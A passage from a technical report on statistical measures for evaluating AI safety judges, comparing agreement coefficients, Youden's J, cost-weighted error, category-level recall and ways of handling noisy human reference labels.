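The expression on the right is known as positive agreement. It is half of the remedy that Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in 1990 for the paradoxes of kappa, which was to report agreement separately for each class:

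$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

Positive agreement is the share of "unsafe" labels that the other rater also gave. Alpha comes close to this figure when such labels are rare. De Vet and colleagues, writing about doctors, describe positive agreement as how likely a colleague is to give the same positive rating. That likelihood may depend on which rater's label is taken first, so the formula includes both *b* and *c* to average over the two raters.

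Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, show that observed agreement is an average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by the raters' average rates of "unsafe" and "safe" labels respectively. For judge H, positive agreement is 50% and has 2% of the weight, while negative agreement is 99% and has 98% of the weight, so observed agreement is 98%.

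Separate figures also clarify the earlier example of the two rheumatologists, who agreed on 83% of patients whether or not they knew the order of the X-rays:

| | Order known | Order unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Agreement on "progression" | 89% | 76% |
| Agreement on "no progression" | 56% | 86% |

When raters knew the order, they agreed better on which patients had got worse but less well on which had not. Neither the 83% overall agreement nor either kappa shows this.

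But positive agreement, like kappa, treats misses and false alarms the same way. It is 50% for both the judge with 20 misses and the judge with 20 false alarms, and 67% for both judges in the shared sample. Splitting agreement by class stops the many safe outputs from hiding poor agreement on the unsafe ones, but it doesn't show which rater caused the disagreement.

Positive agreement treats both raters alike, which suits raters of equal standing. Vanbelle and colleagues use a made-up example in which two obstetricians read 20 traces of babies' heart rates. One calls six abnormal, and the other calls the same six and three more abnormal. Positive agreement is 80%. If the obstetrician who called six abnormal is the reference, the other has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%. If the reference is switched, these figures swap. The data give no reason to prefer either reference, so positive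 agreement is the better summary. It is also the better summary for two human annotators, or for two judges compared with each other. Once one set of labels serves as the reference, recall and specificity are more useful because they measure misses and false alarms separately.

Many papers on safety classifiers report positive agreement under the name F1. Machine-learning researchers usually define F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is mathematically equivalent. An F1 score therefore can't distinguish a judge that misses unsafe outputs from one that flags too many safe ones either.

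### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Recall and specificity often favour different judges, so evaluators who have to pick one tend to look for a single figure. Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, recommend balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity. Their argument concerns judges that measure how often different models misbehave. If a share *x* of a model's outputs is unsafe, the judge will flag

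$$\text{measured rate} = \text{recall} \times x + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - x)$$

(Solving this equation for *x* corrects the measured rate.) Now suppose the judge measures two models. The false alarms largely cancel in the comparison, and what remains is

$$\text{measured difference} = (\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}) \times \text{true difference}$$

The factor in brackets equals recall plus specificity minus one. This is Youden's J, which Youden proposed in 1950 as an index for diagnostic tests. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two always rank judges in the same order.

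In terms of the four counts,

$$J = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+c)(b+d)}$$

J's numerator is half of kappa's, but its denominator contains only the reference's totals, so J changes when the judge and the reference swap places. J is 0.50 for the judge with ten misses in the shared sample and 0.98 for the judge with 20 false alarms. Swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe" doesn't change J, which Collot and colleagues consider an advantage.

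The main example is the pair of judges introduced earlier, who labelled 1,000 outputs with 83 violations. Judge A has a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 14.5%, so its J is 0.61. Judge B has a recall of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, so its J is 0.49. Suppose that 2% of one model's outputs are unsafe and 6% of another's. Judge A would flag 15.7% of the first model's outputs and 18.2% of the second's, while judge B would flag 8.5% and 10.5%. The true difference of 4 percentage points shrinks to 2.5 with judge A and 2.0 with judge B.

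Judge A preserves more of the difference between the models, but it also raises almost twice as many false alarms, which add random variation to the measured rates and make the difference harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference significant at the usual 5% level, an evaluator would need about 3,700 outputs per model with judge A and about 3,500 with judge B. Judge B is better at detecting small differences between models whenever fewer than about 7% of outputs are unsafe. J measures how much of the difference remains after the judge's errors but leaves out the random variation, which matters most when unsafe outputs are rare.

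Collot and colleagues also ran a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models, with between 1% and 50% of their outputs unsafe, and three judges. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. The researchers then chose a judge by each of four statistics, calculated on a separate labelled sample:

| Statistic | How often it chose the best judge | Average loss in pairs ordered correctly |
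|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Mean of positive and negative agreement (macro-F1) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Observed agreement | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| Positive agreement (F1) | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

(The main text gives 200 outputs per model and 800 labelled examples, the appendix 2,000 of each.)

Balanced accuracy clearly performed best, but the conditions favoured it. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false-alarm rate evenly from 0 to 1, so half of the judges were worse than random flagging, and a quarter of a typical model's outputs were unsafe. When Collot and colleagues made violations rarer in the labelled sample, at 0.5% to 5%, observed agreement led to much worse choices and balanced accuracy to only slightly worse ones. They didn't run a version in which the models rarely produced unsafe outputs, and they left out kappa and AC1.

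The argument for J also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's outputs. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that judges may favour outputs from related models. A judge that is lenient towards one model can rank two models in the wrong order even if its J is high.

### How many false alarms a miss is worth

Many evaluators want a judge to catch unsafe outputs, not to rank models. For that purpose, the choice between judges A and B looks like this:

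| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 63 | 47 |
| Misses | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Observed agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Alpha | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Positive agreement (F1) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Every agreement statistic is higher for judge B, even though it misses more unsafe outputs. AC1 has the widest gap of the chance-corrected coefficients in the table. This is partly by design. Gwet wrote in 2002 that if raters are better at recognising negatives than positives, a good coefficient should be higher when positives are rare.

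Judge A has 16 fewer misses but 64 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Collot and colleagues write that balanced accuracy "correctly identifies" judge A as superior, but the counts alone can't establish that.

Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, gives a miss more weight than a false alarm when unsafe outputs are rare. With 83 unsafe and 917 safe outputs, one extra miss lowers recall by 1/83 and one extra false alarm lowers specificity by 1/917, so a miss counts as much as 917/83, or about 11, false alarms. In general, the ratio is the number of safe outputs divided by the number of unsafe ones, so a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

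Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes this objection to J in medicine. The index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, as Youden had written, only when half of the patients are ill. Smits points out that an oncologist who uses J to set the threshold of a lung cancer test would value a missed cancer differently in men and women simply because the disease is more common in men, and this is hard to justify.

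Smits's alternative is to state the costs and add them up. If correct verdicts cost nothing and a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the total cost of a judge's errors is

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}$$

in units of one false alarm. It helps to include two trivial policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything:

| Cost of a miss (*k*) | Judge A | Judge B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
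|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 105 | **83** | 917 |
| 3 | 193 | **177** | 249 | 917 |
| 4 | **213** | **213** | 332 | 917 |
| 11 | **353** | 465 | 913 | 917 |
| 50 | 1,133 | 1,869 | 4,150 | **917** |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, flagging nothing is better than using either judge. Judge B is the best option when a miss is between about 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and judge A is best when it is between 4 and 39 times as bad. Above that, flagging everything is best, which in practice means having people read every output.

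These limits change when unsafe outputs are rarer. Suppose both judges keep their recall and false-alarm rate on 100,000 outputs, of which 1% are unsafe. Judge A then misses 241 unsafe outputs and judge B misses 434, but judge A raises about 6,900 more false alarms. Judge A is now the better choice only if a miss is worse than 36 false alarms, yet its balanced accuracy is still higher by the same margin as before.

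Judges with the same balanced accuracy can also differ greatly in how many misses and false alarms they make. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad (2024), in *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio*, compare two hypothetical tests. One has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the other 90% and 85%, so balanced accuracy is 0.875 for both. At a prevalence of 5%, the more sensitive test makes half as many misses and three times as many false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

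J can still be a reasonable choice. Smits defends it for screening for rare diseases when a positive result leads only to a visit to the doctor. The equivalent for a safety judge is a flag that sends an output to a human reviewer. Treating one miss as equal to 99 unnecessary reviews may then be reasonable, particularly if the miss could be serious. That weighting is less reasonable if a flag automatically blocks an answer or suspends a user's account.

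Statistics can't determine which error matters more, a point that *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, an article on the Youden index, makes about medical tests. But an evaluator rarely needs to know exactly how much worse one error is than the other. To choose between judges A and B at the original prevalence, the evaluator only has to decide whether a miss is worse than four false alarms, which most people could do for a given kind of harm.

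### Fixing the number of false alarms

An evaluator who can't put a number on the harm of a miss may still know how many flags the reviewers can read. If the judges produce scores, the evaluator can set each judge's threshold to stay within that limit and compare recall at those thresholds.

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) measured misses and false alarms separately for a safety classifier of the same name, built by their company, Reflection. On their own benchmark of user requests, the classifier's F1 was 88.8%, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, was 88.5%. They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

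An F1 of 88.5% requires a recall of at least 79%, so DeepSeek must have flagged well over 46.6% of the harmful requests, and more than 5% of the safe ones, when it got that score. Ovalle and colleagues attribute its fall to reasoning models' confidence scores, which cluster near 0 and 1, so any threshold strict enough to remove the false alarms also removes many correct flags.

A 5% limit on the false-alarm rate still allows many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If harmful requests made up 1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, Iris Content Guard would raise about six false alarms for every harmful request it caught. A team with few reviewers would need a stricter limit, and might find that a different model performs best under it.

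### Weighted kappa

The cost formula has no correction for chance. Helena Kraemer, a biostatistician, developed a version of kappa that does, and Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad define it as

$$\kappa_w = \frac{\text{random loss} - \text{expected loss}}{\text{random loss}}$$

The expected loss is the total of the judge's errors, with each miss multiplied by *k*. The random loss is what that total would be if the judge flagged the same number of outputs at random. One minus the ratio of expected loss to random loss is Cohen's kappa in its disagreement form, with this weight on misses.

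For judge A, with a miss priced at three false alarms, the steps are:

1. Judge A makes 20 misses and 133 false alarms, so its expected loss is 3 × 20 + 133 = 193.
2. It flags 196 of the 1,000 outputs. Random flags at that rate would miss 80.4% of the 83 violations, or 66.7, and hit 19.6% of the 917 safe outputs, or 179.7.
3. The random loss is 3 × 66.7 + 179.7 = 380.
4. Weighted kappa is (380 − 193) / 380 = 0.49.

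The same steps for judge B give an expected loss of 177, a random loss of 326 and a weighted kappa of 0.46.

Papers usually state the weight as *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 0.75 here. A weight of one half treats both errors as equally serious and gives Cohen's kappa. A weight equal to the share of safe outputs gives Youden's J, as Smits shows. Kappa and J are therefore the same statistic with different weights. In Collot and colleagues' example, a miss counts as much as one false alarm under kappa and 11 under J. An evaluator who reports either statistic has accepted its weighting of the two errors, perhaps without knowing it.

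Weighted kappa and expected cost can favour different judges, as Smits notes. At *k* = 3, weighted kappa is higher for judge A, although judge A's weighted errors total 193 and judge B's only 177. Judge A flags more outputs, so random flagging at its rate would produce a higher total, and judge A is compared with a worse baseline. In this example the two methods disagree whenever a miss counts as much as about 1.9 to 4 false alarms. Expected cost is the better guide to which judge to use, because the evaluator has to deal with the judge's actual errors, not those of a hypothetical random judge. Weighted kappa is more useful for describing how far a judge improves on random flagging once the weight of a miss is settled.

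If the price isn't settled, an evaluator can calculate both extremes. With a weight of 1 only misses count, and weighted kappa is recall corrected for random flagging. With a weight of 0 only false alarms count. *Disease identification based on ambulatory drugs dispensation and in-hospital ICD-10 diagnoses*, which checks illnesses inferred from prescriptions against hospital records, uses both extremes along with Cohen's kappa for this reason. For the two judges they are:

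| | Only misses count | Cohen's kappa | Only false alarms count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Judge B | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Cohen's kappa, in the middle column, conceals that judge A is much better on misses and somewhat worse on false alarms.

In most statistics software, "weighted kappa" means a version for ordered categories, such as severity grades, that gives partial credit when two ratings are close. With only two categories, this version is the same as ordinary kappa and does not distinguish misses from false alarms.

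### Recall by harm category

Recall, J and expected cost, as defined so far, put all unsafe outputs in one class, which may include anything from insults to instructions for making chemical weapons. Judge M finds 18 of 20 unsafe outputs. If the two it misses are the only two about chemical weapons, its recall is 90% overall but 0% for the category that probably matters most.

*Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of tests for safety filters, breaks recall down by type of risk. On one of its legal test sets, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had an average recall of 39%, but it found none of the unsafe items in one of the 12 risk categories and all of them in another.

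Zeros like this can occur by chance when categories are small. Suppose each category had only five unsafe items and the filter's true recall was 39% in all of them. The filter would miss all five items in a given category about 8% of the time, and the chance of at least one zero among 12 categories would be about 65%. A zero is a good reason to label more outputs in that category before judging the filter.

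Some larger differences between categories are not due to chance. At the 5% limit on false alarms, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Iris Content Guard gives each category its own score, so a team could lower the threshold for chemical weapons alone and accept more false alarms there.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that judges were less reliable on advice in regulated fields than on overt harms such as violence. By the approximation used earlier, the safety verdict Gemma gave less often had about a 30% chance of recurring in another language when the request was for advice or a decision about a person, and nearly an 80% chance when the request involved violence or similar harms. These figures measure consistency rather than recall, but a judge that changes its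 verdict with the language must be wrong in at least one language.

Because of such differences, a pooled recall may also not hold on new data. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violent outputs and 40% of dangerous medical advice. Its recall is about 90% if nine in ten unsafe outputs are violent, and 68% if only half are. This change in the mix of harms lowers recall by 22 points, even if the judge and the overall prevalence of unsafe outputs stay the same.

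Averaging recall over the categories avoids this dependence on the mix but gives every category equal weight. A category with two labelled outputs then affects the average as much as one with 200, and changing one label in the small category moves its recall by 50 percentage points. Collot and colleagues warn about this for balanced accuracy with more than two classes.

Expected cost can take categories into account if misses in each category have their own weight. Suppose that judge M's two misses are about chemical weapons and each count as much as 1,000 false alarms, while judge H's ten misses are all insults and each count as much as five. The weighted errors then total 2 × 1,000 + 18 = 2,018 for judge M and 10 × 5 + 10 = 60 for judge H. Judge H would be a much better choice on this sample, even though its recall is 50% and judge M's is 90%.

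## Checking a judge when human raters disagree about what is unsafe

Recall, specificity and expected cost are all calculated as if the reference label were correct. If human raters mistakenly label a harmless output unsafe, a judge that correctly passes it is scored as having missed an unsafe output. When unsafe outputs are rare, a few such mistakes can make an excellent judge look mediocre.

### A perfect judge with a recall of 65%

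Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, a prevalence of 2%. The reference labels come from human raters with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. They find 180 of the unsafe outputs and miss 20. They also label 1% of the 9,800 safe outputs unsafe, which is 98. A judge that never makes a mistake then gets this table:

| Perfect judge | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 180 | 20 |
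| **Judge: safe** | 98 | 9,702 |

The judge's recall appears to be 180/278, or 65%, and its kappa is 0.75. All 98 apparent misses are safe outputs that the humans mislabelled as unsafe.

The humans mislabel only 1% of safe outputs, but safe outputs are 49 times as common as unsafe ones, so these mistakes make up 35% of the "unsafe" labels in the reference. The judge's apparent recall would rise only to 67% if the humans found every unsafe output, but to 95% if they instead had a specificity of 0.999.

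The problem grows as unsafe outputs become rarer. With the same human raters, a perfect judge would get these figures:

| Prevalence | Apparent recall | Apparent specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 90.8% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 91% | 98.9% | 0.89 |
| 2% | 65% | 99.8% | 0.75 |
| 0.5% | 31% | 99.9% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 99.99% | 0.15 |

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern in medicine. As a disease becomes more common, errors in the reference distort sensitivity less and specificity more.

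An evaluator who knows the humans' error rates can undo the distortion, a problem that *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* treats for medical tests. Take any group of *m* outputs of which the humans called *r* unsafe. If the humans' errors don't depend on the judge's verdict, the number that are really unsafe is about

$$\frac{r - m(1 - Sp_h)}{Se_h + Sp_h - 1}$$

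where $Se_h$ and $Sp_h$ are the humans' recall and specificity. For the 200 outputs that the perfect judge flagged, this gives (180 − 2)/0.89 = 200. For the 9,800 that it passed, it gives (98 − 98)/0.89 = 0, so the corrected recall is 100%. But the correction is fragile. If the evaluator believed the humans' specificity to be 0.995 instead of 0.99, the corrected recall would be 79%.

Errors in the reference can also make a judge look better than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* considers a classifier with 80% recall and 80% specificity, checked against a reference with 90% for both. At a prevalence of 10%, the classifier's recall would appear to be 50% if the two made their errors independently. If the classifier repeated every error in the reference, its recall would appear to be 94%. So an evaluator who doesn't know whether a judge shares the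 human raters' mistakes can't tell whether its measured recall is too low or too high.

### Majority vote

The usual remedy is to ask several people and take the majority label. This works very well if they err independently. With three raters like those above, the majority would mislabel only about three of the 9,800 safe outputs, and the perfect judge's apparent recall would rise from 65% to 99%.

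Independence is a strong assumption, though. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, point out that people who rate the same cases tend to make correlated decisions, depending on their training and on the cases. All three raters may label a safe answer unsafe because the chemistry question sounds alarming, for example. If half of the 98 mislabelled safe outputs looked unsafe to all three raters, the perfect judge's apparent recall under a majority vote would be about 80%. If all 98 did, it would be 66%, hardly better than with a single rater.

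Some evaluators use a vote among language models instead of human raters. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, found that models agreed with one another more than human annotators did, and interpreted this as more stable labelling. But models can also agree because they share training data and model families, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect dependent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Asking one model repeatedly does not solve this problem, since *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated answers to the same item.

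### When automated judges define "unsafe" differently

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used a vote of this kind to study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents it has been given. The study put 346 harmful questions to five models under four conditions and counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were only 0.47 and 0.48. (The paper also gives a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, but this counts a label for whether the answer was accurate as a fourth rater, so it doesn't measure agreement among the three classifiers alone.)

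Overall, the three flagged similar shares of responses. The differences were in what they flagged:

| Type of harm | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
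| All responses | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

At the overall flag rates, a kappa of 0.47 or 0.48 implies that ShieldGemma flagged only about 61% of the responses that LlamaGuard flagged. It would be unfair to count some of the other 39% as misses, because ShieldGemma checks four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), none of which explicitly covers fraud.

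The vote's effective threshold also varies by harm. ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, so a response about fraud needs votes from both other classifiers to count as unsafe, while a response about chemical weapons often needs only one of them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that the broad trends were similar whichever classifier they used. The vote may therefore be good enough for comparing retrieval conditions, but it is a poor reference for measuring any one classifier's recall on fraud.

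### Expert adjudication

An expert can settle the cases where the judge and the raters disagree. In the example of the perfect judge, that means reading 118 outputs instead of 10,000. The expert has to check disagreements in both directions. Checking only the apparent misses can raise the judge's measured recall but never lower it, because the only possible correction is to remove a miss.

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a table for which adjudication would be cheap and informative. Two automated judges labelled 400 responses to harmful requests:

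| | DeepSeek-based judge: unsafe | DeepSeek-based judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard: unsafe** | 36 | 26 |
| **Llama Guard: safe** | 13 | 325 |

The DeepSeek-based judge and Llama Guard agreed on 90% of responses. The DeepSeek-based judge did not flag 42% of the responses that Llama Guard called unsafe, and Llama Guard did not flag 27% of those that the DeepSeek-based judge called unsafe. Even if both judges were right wherever they agreed, the DeepSeek-based judge's recall could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. It would be 58% if Llama Guard was right in every dispute, and 100% if none of the responses that only Llama Guard flagged were unsafe. An expert could resolve this by reading 39 disputed responses.

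Having an expert review only the disputed labels assumes that the agreed labels are right. If the raters and the judge all miss the same 20 subtle cases out of 200 unsafe outputs, the expert never sees them, and the judge's recall appears to be 100% instead of 90%. Having the expert also review some agreed outputs helps little, because a random 500 of the roughly 9,800 outputs that everyone passed would contain about one of the 20.

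*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, used three language models for the first round of labels. A fourth model reviewed the two-to-one splits. People inspected 40% of those splits and some of the cases on which the models agreed. Three experts labelled the inspected cases independently, then compared answers and discussed their disagreements. Blind labelling matters because an expert who knows which verdict came from the judge may defer to it or be harder on it.

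### Comparing the judge with another human

Since human labels contain errors, a judge's kappa with humans means little unless we also know the kappa between two humans. When 2% of outputs are unsafe, two independent raters with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would agree at a kappa of only 0.57, well below the perfect judge's 0.75.

The comparison has to be like for like. Suppose a judge is exactly as good as one of these raters and errs independently. Against the majority vote of three raters its kappa is 0.73, because the vote has removed most of the human errors. Set beside the 0.57 between individual humans, this looks superhuman. But a fourth human checked against the same vote would also get 0.73. (A perfect judge would get 0.98.)

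He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in studies of software engineering, where raters grade things such as code summaries on a scale. On 200 disputed descriptions of code changes, GPT-4's scores for how well the reason was explained had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human score. The humans' alpha with one another was 0.40. When the researchers held out each human in turn and compared that person with the median of the rest, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant. On the full datasets, the best judge from each original study agreed less with the median human score than the held-out humans did in all nine comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

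Testing a judge only on disputed items also gives it a false advantage over human raters. He et al. selected code summaries on which two human raters disagreed, then put a third human in the judge's place. The third human agreed with the two raters' pooled score far better than the raters agreed with each other, and the gap was larger than GPT-4-turbo's. Agreement between the two raters was bound to be low because the summaries were selected for that disagreement.

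Some safety papers report both judge-human and human-human agreement. *MUSE* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.61 between judge and human on its stricter definition of a harmful response, and 0.56 between humans. The judge may be about as good as a person, but the human figure comes from only 50 items, and a sample that small has a standard error of around 0.1 even when the classes are balanced.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that two humans and a judge gave the same label to 948 of 1,050 responses, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.72. These figures imply that roughly 170 to 210 responses received at least one "harmful" label, and that all three raters labeled only about 40% to 50% of those harmful. The judge agreed more with one of the humans than the humans did with each other, which could mean that it is a good judge or that it shares that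 person's habits.

### Latent-class models

Latent-class models estimate everyone's error rates, including the judge's, without a reference label. They treat the true label as unknown and infer it from the pattern of votes. The standard version, by Dawid and Skene (1979), can be run like this:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate the prevalence and each rater's recall and specificity from it.
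3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each output is unsafe, given its votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures settle.

In step 3, a flag from a rater with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by 0.90/0.01 = 90, and a pass divides them by about 10. At a prevalence of 2%, an output has a 2% chance of being unsafe if only one of three such raters flags it, and a 94% chance if two do.

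Two raters aren't enough to fit the model, because their two-by-two table gives only three independent numbers and the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, two recalls and two specificities. Adding a third rater gives seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two raters can be enough if they label two populations with different prevalences. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that each rater's recall and specificity are the same in both populations. An evaluator could use ordinary conversations and deliberate attacks as the two populations, but a judge that detects attacks more easily than subtle harm would violate this assumption.

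In an example from *The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996), a pathologist examined 70 prostate biopsies three times each. A version of kappa for several ratings came to 0.79, but a latent-class model estimated the share of biopsies that the pathologist classified consistently, rather than by guesswork, at only 0.65. Two ratings per biopsy could not have revealed this discrepancy. Even with three, the estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 0.20.

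The bigger weakness is that Dawid and Skene's model assumes raters' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and the judge and all the humans find the same 100 blatant ones and miss the same 100 subtle ones. Every vote is unanimous, so the model estimates that 1% of outputs are unsafe and that the judge and every human have 100% recall, when the true figures are 2% and 50%. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes about a measure of disagreement between judges, a panel gets the same score whether it is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

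Statisticians can add terms for correlated errors, but these require further assumptions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for panels of language models because the models share training data and alignment procedures. Without that assumption, the analysis can give only a range of possible values for the error rates. A latent-class estimate is therefore most useful as a check on other evidence, such as an expert's labels for some of the outputs.

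### Disagreement that isn't error

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that disagreement has three possible explanations. This report has so far considered only one, that somebody was wrong. The researchers studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and built a simple model of how each person decided what was unsafe.

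| Cause of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters misunderstand the task | Some marked a reply unsafe because of what the user had written | Better instructions and quality checks |
| The policy is ambiguous | Some thought that changing the subject was not an adequate reply to a harmful remark | A clearer policy |
| Raters hold different values | College-educated raters called a reply suggesting tea for a cough unsafe, and less educated raters called it safe | Deciding how to take different views into account |

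A majority vote treats all three causes alike. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the causes overlap, since making a policy clearer often means choosing between values.

*PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harm, argues that safety systems should model disagreement instead of reducing it to a consensus. That seems right for claims about how much harmful content a chatbot produces, since people can reasonably differ about what is harmful. It is less convincing for a company enforcing its own rules, because somebody has the authority to decide whether an output breaks them, so a contested output can have a correct label. But recall measured against those labels doesn't apply to anyone with different rules.

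The way evaluators ask for labels can also hide disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced choices, where a rater must pick one label, from "response sets", where a rater may pick every label that seems reasonable. Two raters who both think either label is reasonable may give opposite answers when forced to choose. If a judge breaks such ties differently from humans, plain agreement is a bad guide to which judge to use.

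Guerdan and colleagues tested this on a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who hadn't chosen "toxic" would have accepted it as reasonable. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the best plain agreement with humans whatever rate they assumed. At a rate of 30%, though, it made the same decisions as the human panel on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. At 20% or less, Sonnet was the better choice. Nobody knows the real rate for those raters, which is a good reason to ask raters for every label they consider reasonable. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that the usual approach can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

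### Reporting results without a single reference label

An evaluator can keep the individual labels and report how often the judge flags outputs at each level of human agreement. Here are two invented judges on 2,000 outputs, each labelled by five people:

| Raters who call the output unsafe | Outputs | Flagged by judge P | Flagged by judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Three or four | 18 | 6 | 12 |
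| One or two | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| None | 1,900 | 5 | 5 |

Judges P and Q each find 18 of the 30 outputs that the majority vote labels unsafe, and each raises 15 false alarms, so every statistic calculated from the two-by-two table is the same for both. But most evaluators would want to know, before choosing between them, that judge P finds every output that all five raters call unsafe, while judge Q misses half of them.

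The same table gives recall under different definitions of "unsafe". Judge P's recall is 100% if all five raters must call an output unsafe, 60% if a majority must, and 28% if one rater is enough. Judge Q's recall under the same definitions is 50%, 60% and 28%. Reporting all three figures lets readers use the definition that suits them.

Such levels can indicate how likely an item is to be unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for training safety classifiers on images and text, sorted requests and responses into five levels by how three automated judges voted, and the share that proved unsafe rose with each level. The middle levels often matter most in practice. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with ten raters per item, individual raters matched the dataset's label on only 72.6% of responses written to be close to the policy's boundary.

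Lone "unsafe" votes need more caution when unsafe outputs are rare. If five raters each mislabel 1% of safe outputs at random, about 480 of 9,800 safe outputs will get at least one "unsafe" vote, more than twice the number of unsafe outputs in the earlier example. Most of those votes are slips, not minority views about harm. Weighting each output by its share of "unsafe" votes doesn't remove the slips, and the perfect judge's weighted recall would still be about 65%. Showing the same raters the same outputs again, without their earlier answers, helps distinguish slips from minority views, because people tend to repeat a considered opinion but not a slip.

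## Drawing the labelled sample and estimating how often unsafe outputs occur

At a prevalence of 0.1%, an evaluator has to label about 20,000 random outputs to find 20 unsafe ones. At one minute per output, that is more than eight weeks of full-time reading, and 20 is still a small number. If the judge catches 18 of the 20, its recall is 90%, but the textbook 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a share *r* caught out of *k* unsafe outputs, it is

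$$\frac{r + \frac{z^2}{2k} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{k} + \frac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{k}}$$

with *z* = 1.96. For 18 out of 20 it runs from 70% to 97%. The next table shows how slowly it narrows for a judge that catches 90% of the unsafe outputs:

| Unsafe outputs in the sample | 95% interval for recall | Random labels needed at 2% prevalence | Random labels needed at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
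| 10 | 60–98% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 70–97% | 1,000 | 20,000 |
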